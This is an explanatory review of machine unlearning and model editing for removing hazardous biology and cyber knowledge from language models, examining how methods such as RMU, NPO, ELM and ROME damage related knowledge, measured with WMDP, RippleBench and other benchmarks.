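# Predicting collateral damage when hazardous knowledge is removed from language models

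## What is collateral damage, and how is knowledge removed from a language model?

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. Model editing is narrower and changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one or a few facts. Researchers first took up unlearning for privacy, to delete someone's data without retraining the whole model. More recently they have tried it on dangerous knowledge, such as parts of virology and offensive computer security. Both operations tend to weaken other things the model knows. Collateral damage is this loss of knowledge or ability that the developer meant to keep.

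Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn material on anthrax. Can it still answer ordinary questions about vaccines and immunology? Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, open with this worry, and a close relative of it has numbers attached. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took three models with openly downloadable weights and removed knowledge relevant to biological and cyber attacks. They then set the models two multiple-choice exams with four options per question, so that guessing scores about 25%. One exam, WMDP, covers the knowledge they wanted gone. The other, MMLU, is a general exam across dozens of subjects, including introductory virology and college biology. The scores before and after, in percent, were these:

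| Model | WMDP, biology part | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

After the removal, Zephyr and Yi answered introductory virology questions no better than chance. Their computer security scores also fell, from 65 to 45 for Zephyr and from 84 to 46 for Yi, while Zephyr lost only one point in college computer science. The overall scores in the last column fell by only one or two points for each model because they average dozens of subjects, so large losses in a few subjects barely change them.

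### Weights, representations, loss and gradient

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change from one question to the next. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it produces a long vector of numbers for every token, which represents that token in context. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to have similar vectors.

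The loss measures how badly the model predicted. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise as that weight increased. Training by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, using many texts.

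Collateral damage is possible because a language model uses each of its weights for many texts. A training step on a paper about viral genetics therefore changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions about vaccines.

### Methods that remove a body of knowledge

Unlearning usually requires two collections of text: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents all other knowledge. While removing the targeted knowledge, the developer also trains the model on the retain set to preserve the rest.

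In 2024 Li and colleagues described refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse and proposed unlearning as a further step before a company serves a model to the public. A user who gets past the refusals should then find little dangerous knowledge left in the model. They also suggested that approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, could keep access to the unaltered model, which implies that the altered one would be less useful to them.

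**Gradient ascent** is the simplest method. It runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the loss where training had lowered it. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. The method then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This quantity has no lower limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show the consequence in a small linear classifier, where the gradient for one example is $(1 - p)\,x$ and $p$ is the probability of the answer to be forgotten. As $p$ falls towards zero, the gradient grows towards its full size, $x$, so the updates are largest when the answer has already been forgotten. The weights keep moving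 at a steady rate, and the model drifts further and further from its starting point.

They saw the same thing in a language model on TOFU, a test in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When it had to forget 5% of them, plain gradient ascent soon reduced the model's general performance to zero, and it wrote gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse. Adding a term that trains on the retain set usually helps, and most later methods include one.

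**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It compares the current model with the original, here $\pi_0$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The NPO gradient is the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1 at first, about 0.18 once the text has become ten times less likely, and about 0.02 once it has become a hundred times less likely. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore have little effect on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for every $r$ and the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical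 setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than ascent does. On TOFU, NPO gave usable results even when the model had to forget half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

The NPO formula limits how much the model changes, but it has no term for the knowledge a developer wants to keep. Protecting that knowledge depends on the retain set.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, the method behind the table above, works on the model's internal vectors instead of its output. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ the representation in the original model. RMU picks a random direction $u$ once, keeps it fixed, and minimises

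$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the vectors for dangerous text towards a meaningless point, and the number $c$ sets how far out that point lies. The second term keeps the vectors for other text where they were. Li and colleagues change only three neighbouring layers. Their first version pushed representations towards those of a novice, but in further tests a random direction worked as well. They traced the effect to the length of the vectors, because later layers cannot use activations that large.

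The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily training penalizes damage, but the penalty covers only damage that shows up in the retain set. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected biology and computing texts for it, but left them out because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Training on text too close to the forget set risked teaching the model the removed material again. The knowledge most in need of protection, which was close to the removed material, was therefore the least protected, and Li and colleagues connect the loss of virology knowledge with this choice.

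RMU remains a common baseline, though it does not work well on every model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, score methods by the product of forgetting and retained ability. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B and by 0.01 on Olmo3-7B, but did not change it on Llama3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that the best value of $\alpha$ varied a good deal between models and datasets.

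**Erasure of language memory (ELM)** gives the model an explicit target for what to write instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, place one of two prefixes before a text from the forget set. One attributes the text to an expert in the dangerous subject ($c_-$) and the other to a novice ($c_+$). The original model's own probabilities then define the target for each next token:

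$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_0(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P_0(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

If a technical term has probability 0.10 after the expert prefix and 0.01 after the novice prefix, then with $\eta = 1$ the target makes it ten times less likely. Words that are equally likely after both prefixes keep their original probability. Both results are before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Training moves the model towards this target on the forget set and towards its original output on the retain set. It changes only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the early layers, while the existing weights stay frozen.

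How ELM and RMU compare depends on the model. In Gandikota and colleagues' runs on Zephyr-7B, the two were close. RMU lowered the score on WMDP's biology part to 30.5% and kept MMLU at 57.5%, against 29.7% and 56.6% for ELM. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered the biology score to 32.2% and kept MMLU at 61.6%, while RMU did worse on both, at 46.2% and 56.5%. ELM's own developers ran this comparison, and RMU is sensitive to its settings, so part of the gap may be due to tuning. The difference in fluency on Zephyr is easier to explain by design, because only ELM's objective includes a term for coherent text about the removed topic. When a second model was used to score how surprising each model's text on that topic was, the score rose from 6.0 to 24.8 under RMU but only to 10.9 under ELM.

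*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several other families of removal methods. One fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model's weights. Another trains the model on refusals or on altered versions of the forget set. A developer can also keep dangerous texts out of the training data from the start, which is the approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

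### Methods that rewrite single facts

Locate-and-edit methods begin with a search for where a fact is stored in the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) do this with a procedure called causal tracing. They give the model a prompt about a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, and record all of its internal activations. They run it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, restoring one clean activation each time, to see which ones bring back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the activations that mattered most early in the computation were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer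 that process one token at a time.

Their editing method, ROME, treats one such module as a lookup table. The key is a vector for the subject, and the module returns a vector that encodes facts about it. ROME computes a key for the Space Needle and searches for a returned vector that makes the model output "Paris". It then changes the module's weight matrix so that the key yields the new vector while the vectors returned for other keys change as little as possible on average. Because ROME limits only the average change, which it estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text, an individual fact whose key resembles the edited one can still shift.

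MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), the algorithm computes a small correction for each fact and spreads the batch over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, requires that a good edit change the model's answer to a prompt and to rewordings of it, and that the model still write fluently.

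Editing research has mostly studied facts of this form. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) explains that this is because a subject, a relation and an object make a clear unit to change, with established measures of success. Expertise in virology has no such unit. Results on edits are useful for studying how damage arises because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but they need care when applied to the removal of a whole field of knowledge.

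### What WMDP measures

Researchers in this area usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 computer security and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

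Publishing exam questions on how to build a weapon would be hazardous, so Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science, which a model should keep, and the highest is sensitive information. WMDP tests the middle level, with questions on precursors of the sensitive information, its components, or closely related topics. Experts removed any question they judged sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against US export rules. Li and colleagues expect a model without the middle level to lack the highest one too. They tested this on a private set of more hazardous biology questions, and unlearning also lowered those scores.

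A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan. More important for the study of collateral damage, much of the knowledge WMDP tests has legitimate uses, and the developer removes it because of what it leads to. WMDP's creators tried to limit the damage by favouring offensive over defensive material. They also chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

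*UnlearningSoup* (2026) still pairs WMDP with MMLU, as Li and colleagues did, and runs both on the same Zephyr-7B model. Most of the field's results come from small open models like this one, which are much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026.

### Intended, unavoidable and incidental loss

When a score falls after unlearning, the fall can have three different causes, and they call for different responses.

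Intended loss is what the developer was after, such as Zephyr's drop from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

Some loss is unavoidable when a harmless fact is a component of the dangerous ability. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can rebuild a removed capability from benign pieces that it still has. If so, lasting removal has to take some of those pieces too. How much to remove is then a policy question. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes the extreme case of deleting all high school chemistry so that a model cannot work its way up to something dangerous, and calls this likely overbroad. In computer security, the same knowledge often serves both attack and defence. A model that no longer understands a class of software flaw may write code that contains it.

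Incidental loss has no such justification, because the harmless knowledge shares some of the model's internal machinery with the dangerous ability but is not part of it. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose names often occur together in the training text. A gradient-based method may suppress knowledge of both, although their work is unrelated. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes the same problem in cybersecurity. Checking a security patch and exploiting the flaw it fixes involve much the same vocabulary and, at least in the earlier layers, similar representations, so an unconstrained update aimed at one also affects the other.

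Unavoidable and incidental loss both count as collateral damage, but a better method can reduce only incidental loss. Telling them apart takes more than one score. Li and colleagues' tests of LLMU, an older method that combines gradient ascent with training on uninformative answers, show a clear case of incidental loss. On Zephyr-7B, LLMU lowered the WMDP biology score by only about 4 points, but it lowered college biology by 14 and virology by 15. Losing components of the dangerous knowledge cannot explain these larger drops, because nearly all of that knowledge was still in place.

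RMU's effect on virology is harder to classify. Li and colleagues regard it as overshoot, which is plausible given the Wikipedia retain set. But expert virology must also include some introductory virology. Their table doesn't allow a fair comparison, because none of the other methods they tried on Zephyr removed as much dangerous knowledge. The natural test is to bring several methods to the same level of removal and compare their collateral damage. A loss is avoidable if any of the methods avoids it, provided that method really removed the dangerous knowledge and didn't just stop the model from giving answers in the exam's format.

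### The model against which damage is counted

Measuring collateral damage requires a reference model. Rinberg and colleagues use the original model, subtracting the altered model's accuracy on a topic from the original's. Li and colleagues' table can be read the same way. This comparison takes little compute and shows what a user would want to know, which is what the model can no longer do.

Research that grew out of privacy uses a different standard. Zhang and colleagues want a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, so the proper comparison is with a model retrained from scratch on all the other data. Retraining a large language model this way usually takes too much compute. TOFU avoids this problem by using invented authors, which the model is trained on only in a short final round. Repeating that round without some of them takes little compute.

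The two standards can give different results for the same model. Suppose the original model scores 52% on introductory virology, and a model retrained without the forget set scores 45% because some of the removed texts also covered ordinary virology. An unlearned model that scores 26% has lost 26 points compared with the original and 19 compared with the retrained model. One that scores 48% has lost 4 points compared with the original, but it is 3 points above the retrained model, so by that standard it shows no damage and may have kept something it should have forgotten.

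The choice also changes what counts as successful forgetting. A model that produces gibberish when asked about a removed author no longer reproduces the author's biography, but a model that had never been trained on that biography would answer in normal sentences. When gradient ascent is applied on TOFU, forgetting therefore first improves and then worsens, because the model becomes more like the retrained model and then less like it as training continues.

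The retrained model is an imperfect baseline for dangerous knowledge, because a model trained without a set of papers may still piece together the ability they describe from textbooks and other harmless sources. A developer worried about weapons might therefore want the altered model to know less than the retrained one. Part of that extra removal would then count as damage in a comparison with the retrained model, even though the developer intended it.

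## How far does the damage spread, and which knowledge does it reach?

Researchers who edit single facts were measuring damage to neighbouring facts by 2022, and in 2023 the RippleEdits benchmark introduced the term "ripple effect" for an edit's effects on related facts. For hazardous knowledge, the WMDP paper provided early evidence in 2024. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B fell to chance in introductory virology but lost little in college biology and almost nothing in college computer science, so the loss shrank as the subjects became less like the target. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, lowered the same model's score about as much in college computer science (15 points) as in virology (14 points). It also lowered the average over all MMLU subjects by 17 points.

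The same team also used RMU to remove harmless subjects from Zephyr, to give other researchers more test cases. Removing law lowered the model's score in jurisprudence, a subject it was supposed to keep, from 71% to 37%. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score only from 46% to 41%. Judging by their names, both subjects seem closely related to the ones removed, yet the model lost almost half its score in jurisprudence and about a tenth in econometrics. Exam subjects are too coarse to explain the difference, because they come with no measure of how much material each pair shares.

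### A curve of loss against distance

Rinberg and colleagues replace the handful of exam subjects with a continuous scale. Take a removed topic $c$ and some other topic $c'$ at distance $d(c, c')$ from it. Let $A_0(c')$ be the original model's accuracy on questions about $c'$, and $A(c')$ the altered model's accuracy on the same questions. The ripple curve gives the average loss at each distance $x$:

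$$R_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c, c') = x}\left[A_0(c') - A(c')\right].$$

If the original model correctly answers 80% of the questions at a given distance from the target and the altered model answers 65%, the curve's height at that distance is 15 points. If a method removed only its target, the curve would start high and fall quickly to zero.

The researchers built their benchmark, RippleBench, almost entirely with software. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, named the topic behind each biology question in WMDP, which gave 584 topics. A search system then ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic, and Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article. This produced 352,961 different questions. Distance can be measured by either an article's rank or the cosine similarity between two embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes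 from text.

For the topic "Influenza B virus", the ten nearest articles cover other influenza viruses. Rhinovirus and other respiratory viruses appear at ranks 50 to 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing at ranks 250 to 500. Articles beyond rank 500 are unrelated, such as those on a database program and lists of films. How closely an article at a given rank relates to the topic depends on how well Wikipedia covers that topic. Wikipedia has hundreds of articles close to influenza, but for a sparsely covered subject, the articles may be off topic by rank 50.

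Rinberg and colleagues tested eight publicly released versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, each altered with a different unlearning method. All eight lost most accuracy near the removed topics, and nearly all recovered as the distance grew. The shape of the recovery varied a good deal:

- ELM's accuracy rose smoothly with distance.
- GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, caused steep losses that persisted at every distance. So did tamper attack resistance (TAR), which also trains the model to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge.
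- Representation rerouting, which pushes the vectors for dangerous text into unrelated directions, left distant topics close to their original accuracy. So did PB&J, which removes selected directions from the model's activations.

An earlier comparison had scored the same eight methods on MMLU and reported only minimal losses.

These curves compare methods applied at different strengths. TAR and GradDiff suppressed the target knowledge most aggressively, and methods that suppressed it more generally also caused more loss far from the target. Part of the difference between two curves may therefore come from how hard each developer pushed the removal. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of its strength, someone would have to tune all eight methods to the same WMDP score and redraw the curves.

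The curves may also overstate the loss at long distances. An article can be a neighbour of many removed topics, and RippleBench counts it at each of those distances. On average, a question appears at nearly eight distances. An article at rank 600 for one topic may be at rank 5 for another, so damage from the nearby topic also raises the curve at rank 600. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would probably give steeper curves. Rinberg and colleagues mention this alternative but chose the simpler approach.

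To check the benchmark, 61 crowd workers made more than 5,200 judgements. They saw a topic and two articles and chose the article closer to the topic. When one article was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, they agreed with the benchmark's ranking 85 to 97% of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance, so the benchmark supports comparisons between broad bands of distance but not between neighbouring ranks. The workers also answered 71 to 76% of the benchmark's questions correctly with the underlying facts in front of them, and 46 to 48% without. This gap was about the same at all distances, so the curves probably don't just reflect easier questions further out. However, the workers were not biologists and saw only high-school topics and biology questions that a language model had rated easy, so the specialist questions have had no comparable check.

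### The same method leaves a similar curve in different models

Although each model learns its own arrangement of knowledge, Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the damage curve depends largely on the removal method. ELM's curves for Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B nearly coincided in shape, in height near the target and in how fast accuracy recovered. RMU's curves for Llama3-8B and Zephyr-7B also matched.

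If this is right, a developer could measure a method's curve on a small model and expect roughly the same curve on a larger one, at least for the same subject. But the evidence covers only two of the eight methods, and for RMU only two models of similar size. The claim also fits poorly with the results on how well RMU removes knowledge. In the tests by Gandikota and colleagues, RMU removed far more of the dangerous biology knowledge from Zephyr than from a Llama3-8B model, so we would not expect the two models to lose the same amount of related knowledge. Different settings may explain this, but then the curve depends on the settings as well as the method.

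The damage also depends on how long the unlearning runs. Each of the eight methods had eight saved versions, taken at successive points in the run. Under RMU, accuracy fell steadily from one version to the next. Under ELM, it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, and under GradDiff, some middle versions did better than later ones. A developer who picks the version with the lowest score on the target may therefore get very different amounts of damage depending on the method. Under ELM, accuracy also recovered near the target, where the developer wants it to stay low.

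### Why close neighbours lose less than the exam questions

The altered models did much worse on WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think current methods suppress particular phrasings of the knowledge and leave most of the underlying concept in place. An evaluator who looked only at the WMDP score could therefore believe that a model had lost a whole topic when it had lost much less.

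Other explanations are possible. The researchers note that some neighbours are related only by name. The closest article to "Agent Orange", a herbicide used in war, is about an album with the same title. The gap is also smaller when they measure distance by cosine similarity instead of rank, because ranking exaggerates small differences among very similar articles.

The answer key may also contribute. In RippleBench the correct answer is C for 44% of the questions and B for another 38%. A model that always chose C would therefore score 44%, compared with 25% if the answers were evenly spread. Rinberg and colleagues note that the original and altered models face the same questions, so the bias should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but this holds only if both models respond to it in the same way. An altered model that has lost the knowledge and defaults to one letter, such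 as C, could keep a fairly high score on RippleBench while dropping to 25% on WMDP. Shuffling the answers would show how much this matters.

The choice of forget set may also explain the gap. In RMU's original design, the biology forget set consists of the research papers used to write WMDP's questions, though training never uses the questions themselves. Those questions are therefore closer to the training text than any written from Wikipedia could be. If so, removal follows the content of the forget set, which is specialist literature, and encyclopaedia-level facts on the same topics are already some distance from it.

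The gap could mean that a model has forgotten specialist papers on anthrax but can still explain what anthrax is, which a developer would want. It could also mean that the model fails the exam questions but can still answer equally dangerous questions worded differently, which would be worrying. RippleBench does not distinguish these cases because it labels its questions by distance but not by hazard.

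A loss very near the target may be partly intended. The closest article to the topic "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", and few developers would count a loss there as collateral damage. Many neighbours of a removed topic are also likely to be removed topics, since the 584 topics are concentrated in a few fields. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately avoid saying what a good curve of loss against distance looks like, beyond a broad agreement that the loss should be large near the target and small far from it. To measure collateral damage at short distances, a developer would have to mark which neighbours are harmless and draw a curve for those alone.

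### What counts as near

RippleBench measures closeness by subject matter. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, suggest that this misses part of the damage, because questions with the same form can suffer even when their subjects are unrelated. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about ten famous people and compared the losses on three sets of neighbours. If J. K. Rowling is one of the people to forget, the sets look like this:

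- The domain set asks about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain.
- The entity set asks about people with a direct connection to the target, such as the actress Emma Watson. The Wikipedia pages of the two people must link to each other.
- The syntactically similar set asks the same kind of question about someone else. If the forget set contains "When was J. K. Rowling born?", this set may contain "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

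To build the third set, Chang and Lee masked names, dates and titles in every question. They then calculated the Levenshtein distance between masked questions, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They divided this distance by the length of the longer question and subtracted the result from one to get a similarity between 0 and 1. Two questions count as similar if they score 0.75 or higher. The domain and entity sets contain only questions with a similarity of 0.4 or less to the forget set, so that they are close to it in subject but not in form.

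They used gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that teach the model to say it doesn't know. One of these, IDK, simply trains on such replies, while the other, DPO, trains the model to prefer them to the true answer. All four reached a similar level of forgetting. The researchers scored the answers by averaging four measures, including word overlap with the correct answer and the probability the model gave to it. They repeated the test on TOFU's invented authors, for whom there is no entity set. Their scores imply these losses, as a percentage of the score before unlearning:

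| Method | Real people: entity set | Real people: domain set | Real people: similar form | TOFU: domain set | TOFU: similar form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 | 55 | 42 |
| IDK | 72 | 74 | 77 | 71 | 64 |

For real people, questions of similar form lost the most under every method. Chang and Lee conclude that form matters more than profession or personal connection. They say TOFU shows the same thing, but in their TOFU scores the domain set lost more than the similar-form set under three methods and the same amount under NPO. The TOFU sets have only 34 questions each, so these scores don't refute the result for real people, but they make it much less general. Every set lost at least a third of its score, and the extra loss from similar form is modest compared with the loss all the neighbours share.

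Under gradient ascent, scores fell 51% on questions about people, but around 80% on questions of similar form about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. This is surprising because, if similarity of subject drove the damage, scores on questions about people should have fallen the most. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the published scores for the four non-people categories are identical for gradient ascent and NPO, which looks like a copying error.

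Shared wording doesn't seem to be the only cause of the damage. When Chang and Lee had GPT-4o reword the questions and tested the altered models again, the set that had originally been similar in form still lost more, by about 2 to 9 percentage points. "When was X born?" and "What is X's date of birth?" are worded differently but ask for the same kind of fact, so the damage may depend on the relation being asked about. The remaining gap is weak evidence, though. After gradient ascent, the reworded sets ended at almost the same score, 0.310 for similar form and 0.313 for different form. The similar-form set lost more because it started higher, at 0.702 against 0.617.

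They also ran gradient ascent on one set of questions and tracked the size of the gradient for others. It grew faster for questions of similar form. This fits the idea that such questions are more closely tied together, but the size of a gradient does not show its direction, so two sets of questions could both have large gradients that push the weights in unrelated ways.

In their last experiment, which is the most useful for developers, Chang and Lee used each set of neighbours in turn as the retain set and measured the loss on all three. In one version the model trained normally on the retain set, and in the other it had to keep its output close to the original model's. Training on questions of similar form protected that kind of question best, by an average of 14.7 percentage points in the first version and 7.35 in the second, and did about as well as the alternatives on the other two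 sets. The benefit depended on the unlearning method. With gradient ascent and normal retain training, questions of similar form scored 0.535 when the retain set was also of similar form and 0.239 when it came from the same profession. With NPO, they scored slightly lower with the similar-form retain set (0.374) than with the same-profession set (0.409).

This result offers a possible way around a problem that RMU's developers faced. They did not use biology texts as a retain set because the texts might teach the model the removed material again. A question can resemble the forget set in form without carrying any of its content. For example, training a model on Nelson Mandela's date of birth does not teach it J. K. Rowling's. It is unknown whether this approach works for hazardous knowledge, which Chang and Lee list among the cases they did not study. Expert biology also has no obvious set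 of question templates to copy.

Nearness can also mean the number of links between two facts in a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a relation between two things. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses this definition. For example, a model made to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize should still know about his connection with Germany. The benchmark uses such a fact to test for damage only if its object is more than three links from the removed fact's object and its relation belongs to a different family. These conditions exclude facts from which a model could work out the removed answer, so any loss on the remaining facts is more likely to be incidental. A fact that meets them can still be very close to the removed one in subject matter, as when both concern Einstein. A claim that damage fades with distance therefore means little unless it specifies which definition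 of distance it uses.

### Damage from many edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, and losses that can look harmless after a single edit could add up. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to insert invented facts, such as a false twin city for Porto, one at a time into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They drew four random samples of 1,000 facts, with no subject repeated within a sample.

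For a while nearly every new edit succeeded, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the damage elsewhere. The score on neighbouring facts, which measures whether edits leave similar subjects unchanged, was already falling. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The model also slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

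Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, the model collapsed. It lost nearly all the earlier edits and could no longer do the language tasks or accept new facts. Gupta and colleagues traced the collapse to single edits, which they call disabling edits. These moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. They report the same gradual loss and then sudden collapse for MEMIT. Limiting the size of each edit might prevent the collapse, but it would not by itself stop the gradual loss before it.

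The WikiBigEdit benchmark (2025) tests edits drawn from changes in Wikipedia-based knowledge, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that it does not measure the loss over a range of distances. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, a newer editor that it describes as better than both ROME and MEMIT. In one experiment that edited five facts in a row, the score on the first fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5%. ROME failed after hundreds of edits, so a test of five is little evidence of whether AlphaEdit would also fail.

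In another, more worrying experiment, they edited one fact using between 1 and 10,000 example questions about it, then tested the model on unrelated MMLU subjects. With up to 10 examples, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored between 56% and 59%. With 100, it fell to between 23% and 27%, roughly the level of guessing, whichever fact they edited. A Llama model with 70 billion weights stayed at 81% throughout.

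Model size explains only part of the damage. Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two small models, stayed near 54% in almost every run. The Llama model with 8 billion weights mostly stayed at 63% but fell to about 25% in two of the three series of runs on a physics fact. Heavily editing even one fact can therefore ruin a model, and it is hard to predict which models and facts are at risk.

### Whether edits spread further than unlearning

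Luo and colleagues also compared editing and unlearning directly, making changes at three levels of knowledge, from broad concepts through intermediate ones to specific facts, in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. Most of their results use AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. They conclude that editing spreads too far, changing related knowledge, while unlearning doesn't spread far enough to remove related traces of the target.

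The main measurement behind this conclusion is weak. The spread was estimated with questions that reach the changed fact through an intermediate step. For editing, the share of wrong answers counted as excessive spread, and for unlearning, the share of right answers counted as insufficient spread. These two shares always add up to 100%, so they are the same measurement. A wrong answer after an edit is also ambiguous, because the edit may have damaged a related fact or failed to change one that should have changed with it.

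Their study of open-ended answers gives better support. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rate of unintended changes to related facts was 35% after editing and 15% after unlearning. Loss on unrelated tasks was also more common after editing, at 18% compared with 10% after unlearning. Incomplete forgetting was more common after unlearning, at 35% compared with 20% after editing.

Unlearning seems to be more disruptive than editing when changes are repeated, the reverse of the order for single changes. When Luo and colleagues removed five facts in a row, the score on the first fact fell from 54.2% to 27.2%, while five edits barely affected it. They take this as a sign that unlearning is more disruptive. Their version of unlearning trains the model to give a replacement answer, so the lower score probably means that later removals destroyed the replacement. If the score counted the original answer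 instead, a fall would mean that the unlearning had worked.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dahal and colleagues found that two editing methods did more damage than five of the six unlearning methods they tried, but the sixth, ICU, did the most. The original model scored 0.728 on facts it was meant to keep. That score fell to 0.273 after ICU and 0.514 after AlphaEdit, but rose to 0.938 after NPO, even though NPO also removed more of the target knowledge. Unlearning should not add knowledge, so the rise may reflect practice with the question format, which could hide real losses. Some of the drops may be due to refusals rather than lost knowledge, since the refusal rate was 22.5% after AlphaEdit and 71.5% after ICU.

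Each of these comparisons tests one or two editing methods against a few unlearning methods. RippleBench found large differences among unlearning methods alone, from losses at every distance from the target to almost none far from it. A result for AlphaEdit and ReLearn may therefore reflect those two methods more than editing and unlearning in general.

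## Why does changing one piece of knowledge disturb another?

In 1989, psychologists described how neural networks of about a hundred units lost old knowledge when trained on new material. They attributed the loss to the weights that old and new knowledge share. This explanation also accounts for much of the damage from unlearning and editing, though unlearning appears to be a harder case than the one they studied.

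### The discovery of catastrophic interference

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units to answer simple arithmetic problems, such as 3 + 2. The network represented each digit with three adjacent units in a row of twelve, so 3 and 4 shared two units, 3 and 5 shared one, and 3 and 6 shared none.

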